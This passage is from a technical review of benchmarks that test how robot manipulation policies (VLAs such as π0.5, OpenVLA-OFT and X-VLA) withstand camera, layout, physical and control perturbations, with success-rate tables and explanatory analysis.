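| Cosmos Policy | 97.3 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 86.2 | 88.4 |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0 | 86.7 | 78.7 | 92.2 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 87.4 | 73.0 |
| π0 | 91.9 | 70.1 | 57.5 | 77.3 | 69.5 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 32.9 | 29.5 | 65.8 | 82.3 |
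| MolmoAct | 84.5 | 35.3 | 21.5 | 54.5 | 75.8 |
| NORA | 83.8 | 24.9 | 11.6 | 33.4 | 84.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 95.0 | 55.3 | 40.8 | 75.4 | 70.9 |

Goal objects were out of view in only about 5% of the camera episodes, so missing objects explain little of the damage.

At an equal 10°, turning the scene camera harms several policies at least as much as moving it. Moving looks worse over the full test ranges, but those ranges differ. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 76% of episodes after a 10° turn and 85% after a 10° move, while X-VLA succeeds in 20% and 51%. One would expect this of policies that depend on where things appear in the image. The 10° turn includes nearly 6° of sideways rotation, which shifts the whole picture by about an eighth of its width. A camera that moves and then aims at the centre again keeps the workspace roughly in the middle.

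X-VLA has the best clean score of the nine policies and some of the worst scores under scene-camera changes. A 5° move cuts its success on LIBERO-Object from 97.8% to 37.6%. The form of its output may contribute to this. Most of the other policies command a small change in the hand's pose, and the equation above shows that the direction of such a change depends only on the camera's rotation. X-VLA commands a target pose, and inferring that pose from an image depends on the camera's position as well. It also executes 30 steps before using a new image, compared with 5 for π0.5 and 8 for OpenVLA-OFT. Cui and colleagues call the link with target poses an association, because X-VLA's training data differ too. MolmoAct does about as badly with relative motions, so target poses can't be the only cause of such losses.

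LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-Plus give conflicting results for π0. Compared with OpenVLA-OFT, π0 is about as robust to scene-camera changes in LIBERO-RIG but scores 44 points lower in LIBERO-Plus. Both teams name the same released π0 checkpoint and measure similar clean scores. Even at LIBERO-RIG's harshest position level, 50° around the sphere, π0 succeeds in 36% of episodes, more than twice its LIBERO-Plus average of 15.8%. The wider range in LIBERO-Plus explains some of the gap, but that suite also contains turns of only 2° to 10°, and π0 succeeds in 78% of LIBERO-RIG episodes at 10°. Some other difference in the set-up probably matters, and until someone finds it, the 15.8% average is weak evidence that π0 is unusually fragile.

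### When no loss means no input

On the wrist axis, NORA has the second-best score (84.0%) and the best retention (100%). π0.5, the most robust policy in LIBERO-RIG overall, has the worst retention (70%). Based on these results alone, a developer might choose NORA for a robot with a loose wrist bracket.

But NORA never receives the wrist image, so its outcomes are identical at all five severity levels, and removing the camera would not change them. Lacking the wrist view hurts NORA when the scene camera moves, and its success falls to 11.6%. Unchanged results are evidence of robustness only if the policy uses the perturbed input, which a tester can check by replacing the images with black frames, as Fei and colleagues did.

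NORA's results also measure the benchmark's own noise. Its wrist-axis outcomes should match its clean outcomes exactly, but they differ in 30 of 2,000 episodes. Cui and colleagues haven't found the cause and don't interpret differences that small.

### Which camera matters more

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, asked which camera displacements go together with success. Their policies learned from recordings of real robots in the DROID dataset, and the simulator served only for testing. They varied the positions and orientations of both cameras at random and recorded whether each episode succeeded. For each camera they reduced the displacement to a single number,

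d = ‖p − p₀‖ + β·angle(q, q₀),

where p and q are the camera's position in metres and its orientation, p₀ and q₀ are their normal values, the angle is in radians and β = 1. A 5 cm shift therefore counts the same as a turn of about 3°.

They then trained a neural network to estimate p(d | success), the distribution of displacements among successful episodes. By Bayes' rule,

p(d | success) ∝ P(success | d) · p(d).

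The results are reweighted as if every displacement had been equally likely, which makes p(d) constant and gives the estimated curve the same shape as the success rate plotted against displacement. A narrow peak at zero means the policy succeeds mainly when the camera is in its normal place, and a broad curve means the policy tolerates displacement. The curve can't show how often the policy succeeds overall, because its area is always one.

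For every policy analysed, the wrist camera's curve has a sharp peak near zero and the scene camera's is broader. Raw success rates are also higher with the scene camera displaced than with the wrist camera displaced, at 85% versus 60% of episodes for π0.5, 45% versus 25% for π0-fast, and 50% versus 10% for π0. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two simple tasks with about ten episodes each. The distance measure also favours the scene camera, because a 5 cm shift changes a close-up far more than a view from a metre away.

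This finding and the benefit of having a wrist camera both follow from the policy's dependence on the wrist image. A policy that uses this image to guide its final approach can manage when the scene camera moves. But it has also learned exactly where the fingers appear in the image, so if the wrist camera's bracket is twisted, the policy closes the gripper in the wrong place.

LIBERO-RIG supports this account for policies of the same family when its harshest levels are compared directly. π0.5 still succeeds in 61% of episodes when the scene camera turns by 25°, but in only 19% when the wrist camera twists by 15° and slides by 3 cm. Most of the wrist-camera loss occurs between the 4°, 1 cm level, where π0.5 succeeds in 91% of episodes, and the 8°, 2 cm level, where it succeeds in 37%. At the harshest scene-camera and wrist-camera levels, π0 succeeds in 34% and 26% of episodes respectively,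 and OpenVLA-OFT in 31% and 27%. X-VLA shows the opposite pattern, with 1.5% success after the scene camera turns and 51% after the wrist camera moves, so which camera matters more depends on which one the policy has learned to rely on.

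## Moving the objects and the robot's starting pose

Moving the bowl changes both the image and the motion needed to complete the task, whereas moving only the camera leaves the required motion the same. If the bowl moves 10 cm and the arm repeats a recorded demonstration, the gripper misses it. A policy that locates the bowl by sight can adjust, because the image shows the new position, but one that has learned to reach for the usual place can't.

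### Moving an object without changing the task

Testers can't put objects anywhere they like, because instructions often identify an object by its surroundings. One LIBERO-Spatial task is to pick up "the black bowl next to the cookie box" in a scene with two identical bowls. If a tester moved the target bowl to the far side of the table, the instruction would fit neither bowl, or the wrong one, and testers would learn little about the policy from a failure. In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues therefore shift and rotate the target at random but preserve the spatial relation in the instruction.

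Zhou and colleagues measured how success rates change with the distance the target has moved. The rates for OpenVLA and π0 fall sharply once the displacement exceeds 0.2 units and soon reach zero. π0.5 still succeeds sometimes up to about 0.4 units, before its rate also reaches zero. The hand tends to go to the object's old position, as it also does when the object is missing.

Zhou and colleagues don't define the unit of displacement, so it's unclear how brittle the policies are. LIBERO's scene files give positions in metres, so 0.2 units would be 20 cm if the curve uses the same coordinates. The bowl in the drawer task normally starts within a five-centimetre square, so the policies would still sometimes succeed well outside the range they were trained on. That fits poorly with their remark that even small offsets send the hand to the old position. If the unit is much smaller than a metre,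 the policies are as brittle as the remark suggests. Either way, π0.5 tolerates about twice the displacement that the other two do. When LIBERO-PRO changes object positions in the Goal suite, π0.5 has a 38% success rate, compared with zero for OpenVLA and π0.

### Layout and starting pose in LIBERO-Plus

The layout changes in LIBERO-Plus, which include moving targets and adding objects, cause smaller losses. The starting-pose axis changes only the arm's initial joint angles, by 0.1 to 0.5. This is about 6° to 29° if the values are in radians, the simulator's usual unit.

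| Policy | Clean (%) | Layout (%) | Starting pose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 31.6 | 4.1 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 63.9 | 41.1 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 39.4 | 30.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 | 50.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 72.3 | 43.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites together | 97.6 | 73.2 | 30.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 76.5 | 36.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 70.4 | 6.6 |
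| π0-fast | 85.5 | 70.3 | 24.8 |

Layout changes, which either add objects or move the target, lower success by 30 points on average. When Fei and colleagues scored the two kinds separately, the five policies that coped well with added objects (π0, π0-fast, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA) lost much more when the target moved. UniVLA's 61-point loss across all layout changes must therefore come almost entirely from moved targets. A policy's layout score depends heavily on how many episodes of each kind the tester includes.

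A new starting pose lowers success by 60 points on average, almost as much as moving the camera. This is surprising because the objects are in their usual places, and the arm could return to its normal pose and continue from there. But the demonstrations contain few such returns, so a policy trained by imitation may never get back to the movements it was trained on.

A wrist camera helps when the lighting or the scene camera changes, but not when the arm's starting pose changes. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 37.2% of these episodes with the wrist camera and 43.7% without it. This is likely because a new starting pose also moves the wrist camera, so its first image is unfamiliar too.

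All these policies were fine-tuned on LIBERO, where each object has a usual place. Yang and colleagues avoid this in RoboLab by testing policies trained only on recordings of real robots. RoboLab also lets testers vary object poses. Across its 120 tasks, π0.5 succeeds in 28.0% of episodes and π0 in 5.0%. Unfamiliar positions can't fully explain these low scores, because the scenes and tasks are also new to the policies.

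### Moving the robot or the table

A tester can also change the distance between arm and object by moving the robot. In LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues slide the robot's base diagonally across the floor and rotate it, while the objects stay where they are. The table gives success rates averaged over the four suites:

| Policy | Clean (%) | 1 cm, 2° (%) | 2 cm, 5° (%) | 5 cm, 10° (%) | 10 cm, 15° (%) | 15 cm, 25° (%) |
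|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 98 | 98 | 97 | 94 | 81 | 60 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 96 | 94 | 85 | 67 | 48 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97 | 97 | 95 | 80 | 57 | 40 |
| π0 | 92 | 91 | 85 | 62 | 43 | 26 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 95 | 80 | 56 | 39 | 25 |
| NORA | 84 | 82 | 73 | 56 | 31 | 16 |

A shift of 1 cm has almost no effect, but a shift of 5 cm and 10° lowers OpenVLA-OFT's score by about 40 points. Of LIBERO-RIG's eleven axes, only moving or turning the scene camera lowers the score more at that level.

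Even at LIBERO-RIG's harshest level, π0 succeeds about four times as often as it does from a new starting pose in LIBERO-Plus. The perturbations differ, so the scores need not match. But π0 also does far worse in LIBERO-Plus than in LIBERO-RIG when the camera moves, so something in the LIBERO-Plus set-up may be lowering its scores for both starting-pose and camera changes.

Cui and colleagues also raise or lower the table by 1 to 10 cm, but only in the Spatial and Goal suites. The objects move with the table, but the robot stands on the floor, so the arm has to reach higher or lower. Most policies tolerate small changes. At 4 cm, π0.5 succeeds in 97% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 91%. At 10 cm, those rates fall to 79% and 48%. An arm that repeated a fixed motion would often miss the object or hit the table at 4 cm, so these policies must be adjusting their reach to some extent.

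X-VLA performs best with a shifted base and worst with a new table height, where its success rate falls to 64% at 4 cm and 5% at 10 cm. Its use of target poses may explain both results. If the targets are in room coordinates, shifting the base leaves the correct targets unchanged, because the objects haven't moved, and the controller corrects for the hand's new starting point. Raising the table raises every correct target, so a policy that has learned fixed heights will miss.

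### Changing the scene during an episode

The perturbations so far are in place from the policy's first image. But in a kitchen, someone may nudge the mug while the arm is reaching for it. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with eight kinds of event, each happening once and lasting until the episode ends.

They first run an episode without the event and record every action. They then restore the same starting state and replay the recorded actions until the hand first comes within 18 cm of a chosen object. At that moment they apply the event, for example by moving the target to another spot on the same surface, and the policy takes over. The two runs are identical until the event, so differences in the earlier approach can't affect the comparison, as they can with an ordinary pair of clean and perturbed episodes.

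The benchmark has 8,000 such pairs, 1,000 for each event. Zhang and colleagues took the starting scenes from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, so even the undisturbed runs contain a perturbation. This is probably why π0.5 succeeds in only 79.7% of them, compared with about 97% on clean LIBERO.

All 14 policies do worse with the event, by 11.0 to 25.7 points. The losses depend strongly on what changes:

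| Event | Average drop (points) | Range across policies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Target moves | 39.9 | 23.9 to 52.5 |
| Image noise and a partly blocked view begin | 29.7 | 17.3 to 67.9 |
| Destination moves | 27.9 | 13.8 to 52.4 |
| Camera shifts | 25.8 | −0.9 to 55.9 |
| Five irrelevant objects appear | 11.8 | 3.5 to 26.3 |
| An obstacle appears near the target | 4.5 | 1.8 to 8.3 |
| Colours of the scene change | 4.0 | 0.0 to 24.4 |
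| Lighting changes | 1.3 | −0.7 to 7.6 |

Moving the target hurts performance more than any other event for 11 of the 14 policies. X-VLA does slightly worse when the camera shifts, and Fast-WAM and DiT4DiT, two policies built on video prediction, do worst when the noise begins.

Some of the loss from moved objects may be unavoidable, because some of the changed tasks may no longer be feasible. Zhang and colleagues checked automatically that a moved object rests on its surface, stays visible and within the workspace, and touches nothing new, but they have not finished a human check of feasibility. The loss also depends on the settings. Each event comes in two versions, for example with different directions or distances. When the destination moves, the success rate of one policy, HiMem-WAM, differs by 36 points between versions, though part of that gap may come from their different starting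 scenes.

The average drop can also make a weak policy look robust. SmolVLA, a small VLA, has the smallest drop, from 26.1% to 15.0%, but it fails after the event in 56.1% of the cases it had solved without one. MolmoAct2 drops slightly more, from 80.3% to 66.9%, but fails in only 20.8% of the cases it had solved. With the event, it still solves 5,091 of those cases and fails 1,336, and it solves 264 cases it had failed without the event. Between 3% and 12% of episodes, depending on the policy, never reach the event but still count in the average.

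### Is a sudden change harder?

A policy may fail after an event because the new scene is hard in itself or because the change arrives mid-task. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues ran the 1,000 camera cases a third way, with the camera already in its new position at the start:

| Policy | Camera not moved (%) | Moved from the start (%) | Moved during the episode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
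| X-VLA | 68.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| π0.5 | 79.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 |

All three policies do better when the camera moves later. By then the arm has come close to the object using familiar images, and less of the task remains. X-VLA solved 106 cases with the camera unmoved and with a late move, but failed them when the camera was moved from the start. In 74 of those 106 failures, the hand never got within 18 cm of the object. The unfamiliar view seems to cause most of the loss, and progress made before the move offsets part of it.

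Zhang and colleagues ran no such comparison for moved objects, and the result may not carry over to them. If a mug moves partway through a task, the robot's progress towards the mug's old position becomes less useful, and the robot may have to undo some of it. It is therefore unclear how much of the 40-point loss from a moving target comes from the timing.

### Acting before looking again

Most of these policies carry out several actions from each chunk before using a new image. If the mug moves just after the policy has chosen a chunk, the arm keeps heading for the old position until the policy uses a new image. In the main test, π0.5 carried out a median of two leftover actions after the event, OpenVLA-OFT four and Cosmos Policy seven. At LIBERO's normal 20 commands per second, seven actions take about a third of a second. X-VLA carries out 30 actions per image, so it can go 1.5 seconds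 without new information.

Looking more often should help if this delay is the main problem. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of actions per look on a fixed set of 800 pairs that covers all eight events. Each cell gives the success rate without the event, then with it:

| Policy | 2 actions per look (%) | 8 actions per look (%) | 16 actions per look (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 21.9 / 10.8 | 52.4 / 29.5 | 60.4 / 39.2 |
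| π0.5 | 74.1 / 61.1 | 80.0 / 67.2 | not tested |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 61.2 / 41.9 | 69.2 / 51.4 | 66.1 / 50.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 38.2 / 18.2 | 47.6 / 28.0 | 43.9 / 25.9 |

Every policy has its lowest success rate when it receives a new image every two actions, with or without the event. The event lowers π0.5's success rate by about 13 points at both settings, although at two actions per image it should receive a new image within about a tenth of a second. X-VLA's drop shrinks to 11 points at two actions per image, but only because it rarely succeeds there even without the event.

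For X-VLA and GR00T-N1.7, the test doesn't isolate the effect of looking rate, because Zhang and colleagues also shortened the chunks that these two policies predict. But π0.5 and Fast-WAM show the same pattern, and their chunk length stayed the same. Frequent looks may hurt performance because each new chunk can start a slightly different motion, so the arm keeps changing course.

The camera test also contains failures that delay can't explain. In 84 cases, a policy succeeded when the camera stayed in its original position and when it was in the new position from the start, but failed when the camera moved during the episode. In all 84, the policy received a new image after the move, and in 13 the arm carried out no actions left over from before it.

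## Changing physical properties, dynamics and robot hardware

A camera image shows that a mug has moved, but not that it is heavier, that a motor is weak or that commands arrive late. These changes become visible only when the arm moves differently than expected, so a policy that interprets every image correctly can still fail. Some of these changes are to the objects and others are to the robot.

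### Size, mass and friction in COLOSSEUM

Object size is the only visible property in this group. Pumacay and colleagues scale each object within its own range, so a basketball can be 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal size but a hockey stick only 0.95 to 1.05 times. They keep the ranges narrow enough that a scripted robot can still complete the task.

Resizing the handled object lowers average success rates only slightly over the 18 tasks with results, from 38.3% to 35.6% for PerAct and from 42.2% to 35.3% for RVT. The effect on individual tasks varies much more. Resizing the oven knobs by up to half in either direction lowers RVT's success rate from 88% to 28% but raises PerAct's from 24% to 40%.

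For mass and friction, the evidence comes down to two tasks. Pumacay and colleagues report results for four, but in the other two PerAct and RVT almost never succeed even without a change. In one of the useful tasks the robot drags a block with a stick, and in the other it scoops up a cube with a spatula:

| Task and policy | Clean (%) | Tool resized (%) | Block or cube resized (%) | Mass changed (%) | Friction changed (%) |
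|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag, PerAct | 36 | 40 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Drag, RVT | 84 | 92 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Scoop, PerAct | 76 | 72 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Scoop, RVT | 80 | 64 | 80 | 68 | 72 |

Each success rate comes from 25 episodes, so one episode changes it by four percentage points. RVT's results with altered mass or friction are within three episodes of its unperturbed results. PerAct's successes at dragging fall from nine to three when the friction changes, the only large effect of mass or friction in the table. Pumacay and colleagues suggest that RVT's way of predicting poses is more robust, but two tasks are too few to show that. Shrinking the block by up to half lowers success far more than changing any object's mass.

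Mass and friction might matter more than these results suggest, partly because of the ranges tested. The friction coefficient varies only between 0.75 and 1.0, so the object never becomes slippery. The stick's mass varies from 0.5 to 2.5 and the spatula's from 1 to 5, presumably in kilograms.

The second reason is that PerAct and RVT control the arm by outputting the hand's next pose and whether the gripper should be open or closed. The robot's controller then moves the arm to that pose, using as much force as it needs, up to the motors' limits. A heavier stick calls for much the same poses as a light one, and the controller supplies the extra force. The policy can't command a tighter grip because its output doesn't include grip force. Extra weight matters only if the object slips or the arm falls short of its target.

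*Colosseum V2* keeps the two size axes but lists no axis for mass or friction. Morgan and colleagues find that resizing the handled object has no effect or even helps, since a larger banana, for example, is easier to scoop. They acknowledge that their rigid-body simulation doesn't fully capture friction and contact.

### How much a simulated mug weighs

Few suites test VLAs on mass or friction, and neither COLOSSEUM nor LIBERO-MOR varies an object's centre of mass. LIBERO-MOR's object dynamics axis multiplies mass and friction by random factors, which lie between 0.5 and 2 at the strongest level. The seven policies that Chen and colleagues tested retain 70% of their clean success on average, but the loss doesn't grow with the size of the change. π0.5 succeeds in 66.5% of episodes at the mildest level and 71% at the strongest, while OpenVLA-OFT goes from 60% to 63%. The loss therefore probably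 comes from the unexplained difference between clean and perturbed runs that also affects this benchmark's mildest image changes.

A factor of two is small because LIBERO's objects are very light. Xu (2026) points out in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* that LIBERO gives every object the same density, 100 kilograms per cubic metre, a tenth that of water. The white mug weighs 16.5 grams, so LIBERO-MOR's strongest setting varies its weight between 8 and 33 grams, a difference that would hardly affect a robot arm.

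Xu made LIBERO's containers heavier, as if they held realistic contents, but kept their shape. The mug, for example, weighs 186 grams when full of coffee. Either the instruction mentions the contents or the image shows them, so a policy has a cue that the object is heavier. Six VLAs attempted 23 tasks with both the original and the heavier objects. They succeeded less often with the heavier objects, and most lifted them the same way as the originals. In one example, π0.5 drops the full mug. Three policies did move differently, but in response to the new words or pixels, and none of the policies slowed down to lift heavy objects the way people do.

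Xu also looked for information about weight inside seven pretrained VLAs by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on their internal activations to predict which of two objects is heavier. Using the activations for the object's name, the probe beat chance by 19 percentage points, compared with 41 points for the object's category. Category has an advantage in this comparison, because a choice among many categories can beat chance by more than 50 points, the most possible for a two-way choice. But loudness and price are also two-way choices, and the probe beat chance by about 30 points on each. The networks seem to hold less readable information about weight than about some less useful properties.

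Much larger changes do cause large losses. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) made LIBERO's objects 100 times heavier, which would bring the mug to 1.65 kilograms. Five policies then succeeded in 55% to 63% of episodes, whereas four of them score above 90% on clean LIBERO in LIBERO-RIG's tests. The heavy object pulls the arm below its intended path as soon as the gripper lifts it. Adding a program that estimates this sag and corrects the commands raised success to between 64% and 77%, so at least part of the loss was avoidable.

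They also cite a suite called *RoboTwin-Phys*, where randomizing physical conditions, table geometry and camera pose together lowers π0.5's success rate from 76.8% to 31.6%. Changes to appearance and layout lower it by at most six points. The camera and table changes could account for much of the larger drop, so it can't be attributed to physics alone.

### When the robot misexecutes its commands

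LIBERO-RIG leaves the objects alone and changes the robot. Four of its axes are latent faults, which the camera images don't reveal, and a fifth changes the rubber pads on the gripper. The table gives success rates averaged over the five severity levels:

| Policy | Clean (%) | Rotated frame (%) | Gain error (%) | Control rate (%) | Pose noise (%) | Gripper pads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
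| X-VLA | 97.6 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 55.7 | 92.7 | 87.0 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3 | 78.1 | 87.6 | 41.9 | 97.1 | 88.0 |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0 | 66.3 | 91.1 | 65.3 | 96.8 | 87.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.1 | 93.2 | 84.6 | 96.8 | 88.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6 | 67.3 | 91.0 | 66.1 | 96.4 | 87.2 |
| π0 | 91.9 | 65.2 | 88.1 | 77.5 | 91.2 | 83.3 |
| MolmoAct | 84.5 | 50.7 | 75.9 | 50.0 | 84.5 | 75.1 |
| NORA | 83.8 | 46.0 | 77.1 | 59.9 | 83.8 | 74.5 |

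Despite its extra visual training, OFT-Plus does no better than OpenVLA-OFT on any of these five axes.

A rotated action frame imitates an error in the calibration between camera and arm. If a is the policy's command, the robot executes

a′ = R(ẑ, dv) a,

where R is a rotation about the vertical axis, v is 2°, 5°, 10°, 15° or 25°, and d is +1 or −1 and sets the direction for the episode. The gripper command stays as it was. This is the hidden rotation that moving a camera causes, but without the unfamiliar images. At 25° it is the most damaging of LIBERO-RIG's eleven axes, with an average success rate of 28%.

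This fault causes what statisticians often call concept shift, in which the right action for a given input changes. The first image is identical to the one from a robot without the fault, but if a*(x) was the right command for image x, the right command is now R(ẑ, −dv) a*(x). So at the first step p′(x) = p(x), while p′(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). This is the reverse of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right action for each input does not. Training the policy on more varied scenes can't fix the fault, because the image doesn't show the rotation, and a fixed correction can't either, because the direction varies between episodes.

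The robot's own motion does reveal such faults. The program in *RoboAda* compares the motion each chunk of commands produced with the motion a healthy robot would have made. It uses the difference to estimate how the robot now responds, then adjusts the next commands without changing the policy. When the robot executes every command too weakly, the program's estimate of the response strength settles near the true value within four to six chunks. The program raised the average success rate of five policies across eleven physical faults from 27.8% to 62.9%.

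Commands that are too weak or too strong are LIBERO-RIG's second latent fault, called gain error:

a′ = clip((1 + dv) a, −1, 1), with v from 0.05 to 0.5.

Clipping keeps each command value within the controller's limits. Most policies lose only four to seven points on average. Cui and colleagues hypothesize that the policies may correct for the change by continuing to move when the next image shows the arm still short of the target. This correction has limits, since at the strongest level Cosmos Policy falls to 62% and MolmoAct to 55%. Clipping also prevents full compensation at that level, because a command value already above 0.5 can't double.

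### Why target poses withstand miscalibration

X-VLA, which commands target poses instead of relative motions, loses less than one point to either a rotated frame or a gain error.

Suppose a relative policy sends a chunk of commands that should move the hand 5 cm sideways. If the frame is rotated by 25°, the hand travels 5 cm but 25° off course, and ends up about 2.2 cm from where it should be (2 · sin(12.5°) · 5 cm). The policy can't correct this error until it receives a new image.

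With a target pose, the controller recalculates the remaining displacement e at every control step, using the arm's true position. Say the arm covers a fraction k of that displacement per step. Under the rotation, the remaining displacement becomes

e′ = (I − kR) e, with length |e′| = √(1 − 2k cos v + k²) · |e|.

Cui and colleagues measured that the arm covers about 17% of a requested displacement (k = 0.17) in one step at the normal control rate. Each step therefore leaves 83% of the remaining distance on a healthy robot and 85% with a 25° rotation. The rotation curves the hand's path slightly but barely delays its arrival. After 30 steps, less than a millimetre of a 10 cm reach is left. The same argument covers gain errors, which change k but not the target.

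The advantage depends on a correct target, so it disappears when the camera moves or the table rises. X-VLA also differs from the other policies in training data and chunk length, but this explanation follows from the geometry and closely matches the results.

### Running the controller at the wrong rate

Cui and colleagues ran the controller at 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 commands per second instead of the usual 20, while keeping the total time per episode constant. They had recorded a prediction that the effect would be mild, but at 5 commands per second the average success rate fell from 93% to 15%.

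When commands arrive at 20 Hz, the arm has 50 milliseconds to carry out each one and covers about 17% of the commanded displacement before the next arrives. Policies trained at this rate have learned to compensate by commanding far more movement than they need. At 5 Hz, the arm has 200 milliseconds and covers about 64%, so the same command moves it almost four times as far.

When Cui and colleagues replayed one chunk of eight OpenVLA-OFT commands, the hand travelled 4.8 cm at 20 Hz and 17.4 cm at 5 Hz. The chunk comes from a single episode, so it illustrates the overshoot but doesn't give a typical size. Each command moves the arm further at 5 Hz, but commands come a quarter as often, so the arm doesn't move faster overall. The gripper needs about six steps to close at 20 Hz but closes within one at 5 Hz, so the learned timing of the grasp is wrong too.

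At 5 Hz, OpenVLA-OFT also goes longer without a new image. It uses one every eight commands, which is every 0.4 seconds at 20 Hz and every 1.6 seconds at 5 Hz. Cui and colleagues changed one factor at a time to find which matters most. The policy retains 10% of its clean success in the standard 5 Hz test, 21% with four times as much time per episode, and 80% with the interval between images restored to about 0.4 seconds. The time limit matters much more for π0.5, which already uses a new image every five commands.

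More frequent images lowered success in the LIBERO-MAX tests, where the controller ran at its normal rate. The two findings are consistent if success depends on how far the arm travels between images. Two commands at 5 Hz move the hand about as far as eight at 20 Hz, so restoring the time between images also restores the distance OpenVLA-OFT normally moves between them. But two commands at 20 Hz move the hand only about a centimetre.

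Faster control is less harmful, but its effect differs between policies. At 100 Hz, π0.5 still succeeds in 92.9% of episodes, but that rate fell to 49.0% when Cui and colleagues made it carry out all ten commands in each chunk before using a new image. Cosmos Policy's success rate already collapses at 50 Hz, where most of the other policies are barely affected. Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA, the two policies that predict video together with their actions, have the lowest average scores on this axis. Training on video at a fixed frame rate may tie a policy's actions to that rate, though two policies are weak evidence for this.

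### Late and missing commands

LIBERO-MOR tests two other timing faults. Chen and colleagues delay every command by one, three or five steps, or replace a random 5%, 10% or 20% of commands with zeros:

| Policy | Delay 1 (%) | Delay 3 (%) | Delay 5 (%) | 5% dropped (%) | 10% dropped (%) | 20% dropped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 35.0 | 73.5 | 76.5 | 72.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 65.0 | 55.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 66.0 |
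| OpenVLA-OFT | 59.0 | 44.0 | 14.5 | 64.5 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| UniVLA | 51.0 | 34.0 | 15.5 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 49.5 |

Dropping more commands makes almost no difference, but all seven policies get steadily worse as the delay grows. A five-step delay is only a quarter of a second at 20 Hz.

For a policy that outputs relative motions, a zero command keeps the arm where it is, so losing a fifth of the commands makes the arm travel about a fifth less. This is similar to a 20% gain error and just as easy to correct from the next image. With a delay, five earlier commands are still waiting when the policy receives a new image. The policy plans from the arm's position in that image, but the arm carries out the waiting commands before the new ones. At the speed of the 20 Hz chunk above, five commands move the hand about 3 cm, far enough to miss a grasp.

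Random errors in the commands do less harm than a rotated frame or a delay. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, lowers π0.5's score from 73.0% at the mildest setting to 68.5%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 63.5% to 51.0%. Random errors partly cancel over an action chunk, but a rotated frame or a delay causes errors that all point the same way.

### Worn and oversized gripper pads

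The gripper's two rubber pads are visible only in close-up images from the wrist camera. Cui and colleagues either shrink the pads, to imitate wear, or enlarge them, by 5% to 25% in each dimension. The policies lose around 10 points on average, but the loss differs between shrinking and enlarging.

Replayed human demonstrations succeed almost as often with worn pads as with normal ones, but only 37% to 72% as often with the largest pads as with normal ones. About half of the test episodes use worn pads, so if those also have little effect on policies, oversized pads reduce policy success by roughly twice the average drop.

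Large pads narrow the gripper's 79 mm opening by only 2 mm, so they leave almost as much room for the object. With the largest pads, no policy put the mug into the microwave in more than 2 of its 22 episodes. The gripper still picked up the mug but dropped it on the way. A replayed demonstration can't adjust its grip, so its failure doesn't prove that the task has become impossible.

### Does noise in the reported hand pose matter?

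LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR both add random noise to the hand's reported position and orientation, but their results differ sharply. In LIBERO-RIG, the average success rate is 93.1% with mid-level noise and 93.2% without noise. In LIBERO-MOR, pose noise is the second most damaging of 22 perturbations, after occlusion, and the policies retain only 39% of their unperturbed success rate.

The noise is stronger in LIBERO-MOR than in LIBERO-RIG, but not by enough to explain the gap in OpenVLA-OFT's success rates. LIBERO-RIG's levels run from 2 mm and 0.5° to 50 mm and 8°, and LIBERO-MOR's from 10 mm and 5° to 50 mm and 15°. OpenVLA-OFT averages 96.4% over LIBERO-RIG's five levels but falls to 24% in LIBERO-MOR at 30 mm and 10°. Cui and colleagues also replaced the pose reported to OpenVLA-OFT with random or frozen values, and the model still succeeded in 97% of LIBERO-Spatial episodes, so even unlimited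 noise in that input was harmless in their set-up.

The choice of policies explains some of the gap. NORA and MolmoAct never receive the hand's pose, so their unchanged scores are not evidence of robustness. X-VLA uses the pose because it has to relate its target poses to the hand's current pose, and it loses 20 points at LIBERO-RIG's strongest level. But the results also conflict for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, which appear in both benchmarks, although the checkpoints may differ.

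The remaining difference is where the noise enters. In LIBERO-RIG, it reaches only the policy, and the controller still uses the true pose. When Cui and colleagues added the same noise to the controller's own estimate, the arm actually moved incorrectly. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial was 98% at 5 mm, 89% at 10 mm and 47% at 20 mm. This resembles its decline in LIBERO-MOR, from 52% at 10 mm to 24% at 30 mm.

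Chen and colleagues describe their noise as a change to the policy's input only. Their own results make that hard to accept for some policies, as a comparison with a second test shows. In that test they replace all the robot's readings with zeros at every step:

| Policy | Clean (%) | Noise 10 mm, 5° (%) | Noise 30 mm, 10° (%) | Noise 50 mm, 15° (%) | Readings all zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
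| π0.5 | 97.0 | 68.5 | 48.0 | 31.0 | 70.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 59.5 | 33.5 | 16.5 | 64.5 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 47.0 | 24.0 | 11.0 | 55.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 32.5 | 0.5 |
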